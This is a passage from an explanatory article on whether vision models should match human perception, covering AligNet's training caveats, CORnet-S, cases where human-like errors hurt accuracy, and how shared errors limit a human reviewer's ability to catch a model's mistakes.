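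AligNet's results need particular caution because the researchers trained the models to produce the judgements that the tests measure. The student models started from different kinds of training and ended with similar internal arrangements of pictures, but copying the same teacher would produce that similarity whether or not the teacher worked like a brain. The tests also used ordinary photographs, so they can't show whether an aligned model ignores tiny alterations or whether people could recognise its metamers. A model might pick the starfish as the odd one out, as people do, and still label it differently after a change in brightness that nobody can see.

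CORnet-S was among the best predictors of activity in the primate brain, yet it made almost the same errors as a standard network. A convincing claim of human-like vision would need a model to do well on measures of both brain activity and behaviour, including on tests that its developers had not trained it for.

### Should models see as people do?

In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Muttenthaler says he wants to find what models still need in order to perform like people and organise what they learn as people do. Human likeness is the right goal for some uses. Athreya and Malladi point out that designers have begun to use vision models in place of human viewers, for instance to judge whether a chart is readable. A model that can tell more colours apart than people can would approve charts that people can't follow.

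For other uses, matching people would make a model worse. People named 71.9 per cent of the silhouettes correctly, so GPT-5.4 Pro would lose 13 percentage points of accuracy if it reproduced their errors exactly. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that perfect alignment may not always be desirable, since human judgement contains flaws and contradictions, and that ideas of similarity may differ between individuals and cultures. AligNet applies one learned set of judgements everywhere, but the right comparison can depend on context. A buyer would compare a red car with a blue car, while someone sorting by colour would group it with a fire engine.

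Alignment might also erase useful detail, because it moves pictures from the same basic category, such as two breeds of dog, closer together. So far there is little sign of this. Alignment raised DINOv2's one-example accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds to 2.7 times its earlier level. But people can learn to see the differences between breeds. A stricter test would measure how well a model predicts sex from retinal photographs before and after alignment, because people's judgements of similarity are unlikely to preserve a cue that even specialists can't readily use.

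Matching human perception is therefore the right goal when people's judgment defines the correct answer, such as which products look alike, but not when the answer is a fact about the world, such as whether an object is a gun.

Human-like errors are a particular drawback when a person checks the model's work. Suppose the model and the reviewer each classify 80 per cent of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 per cent of images. With a kappa of 0.22, both will be wrong on about 7.5 per cent. With a kappa of 1, both will be wrong on the same 20 per cent, so the reviewer would catch none of the model's mistakes.
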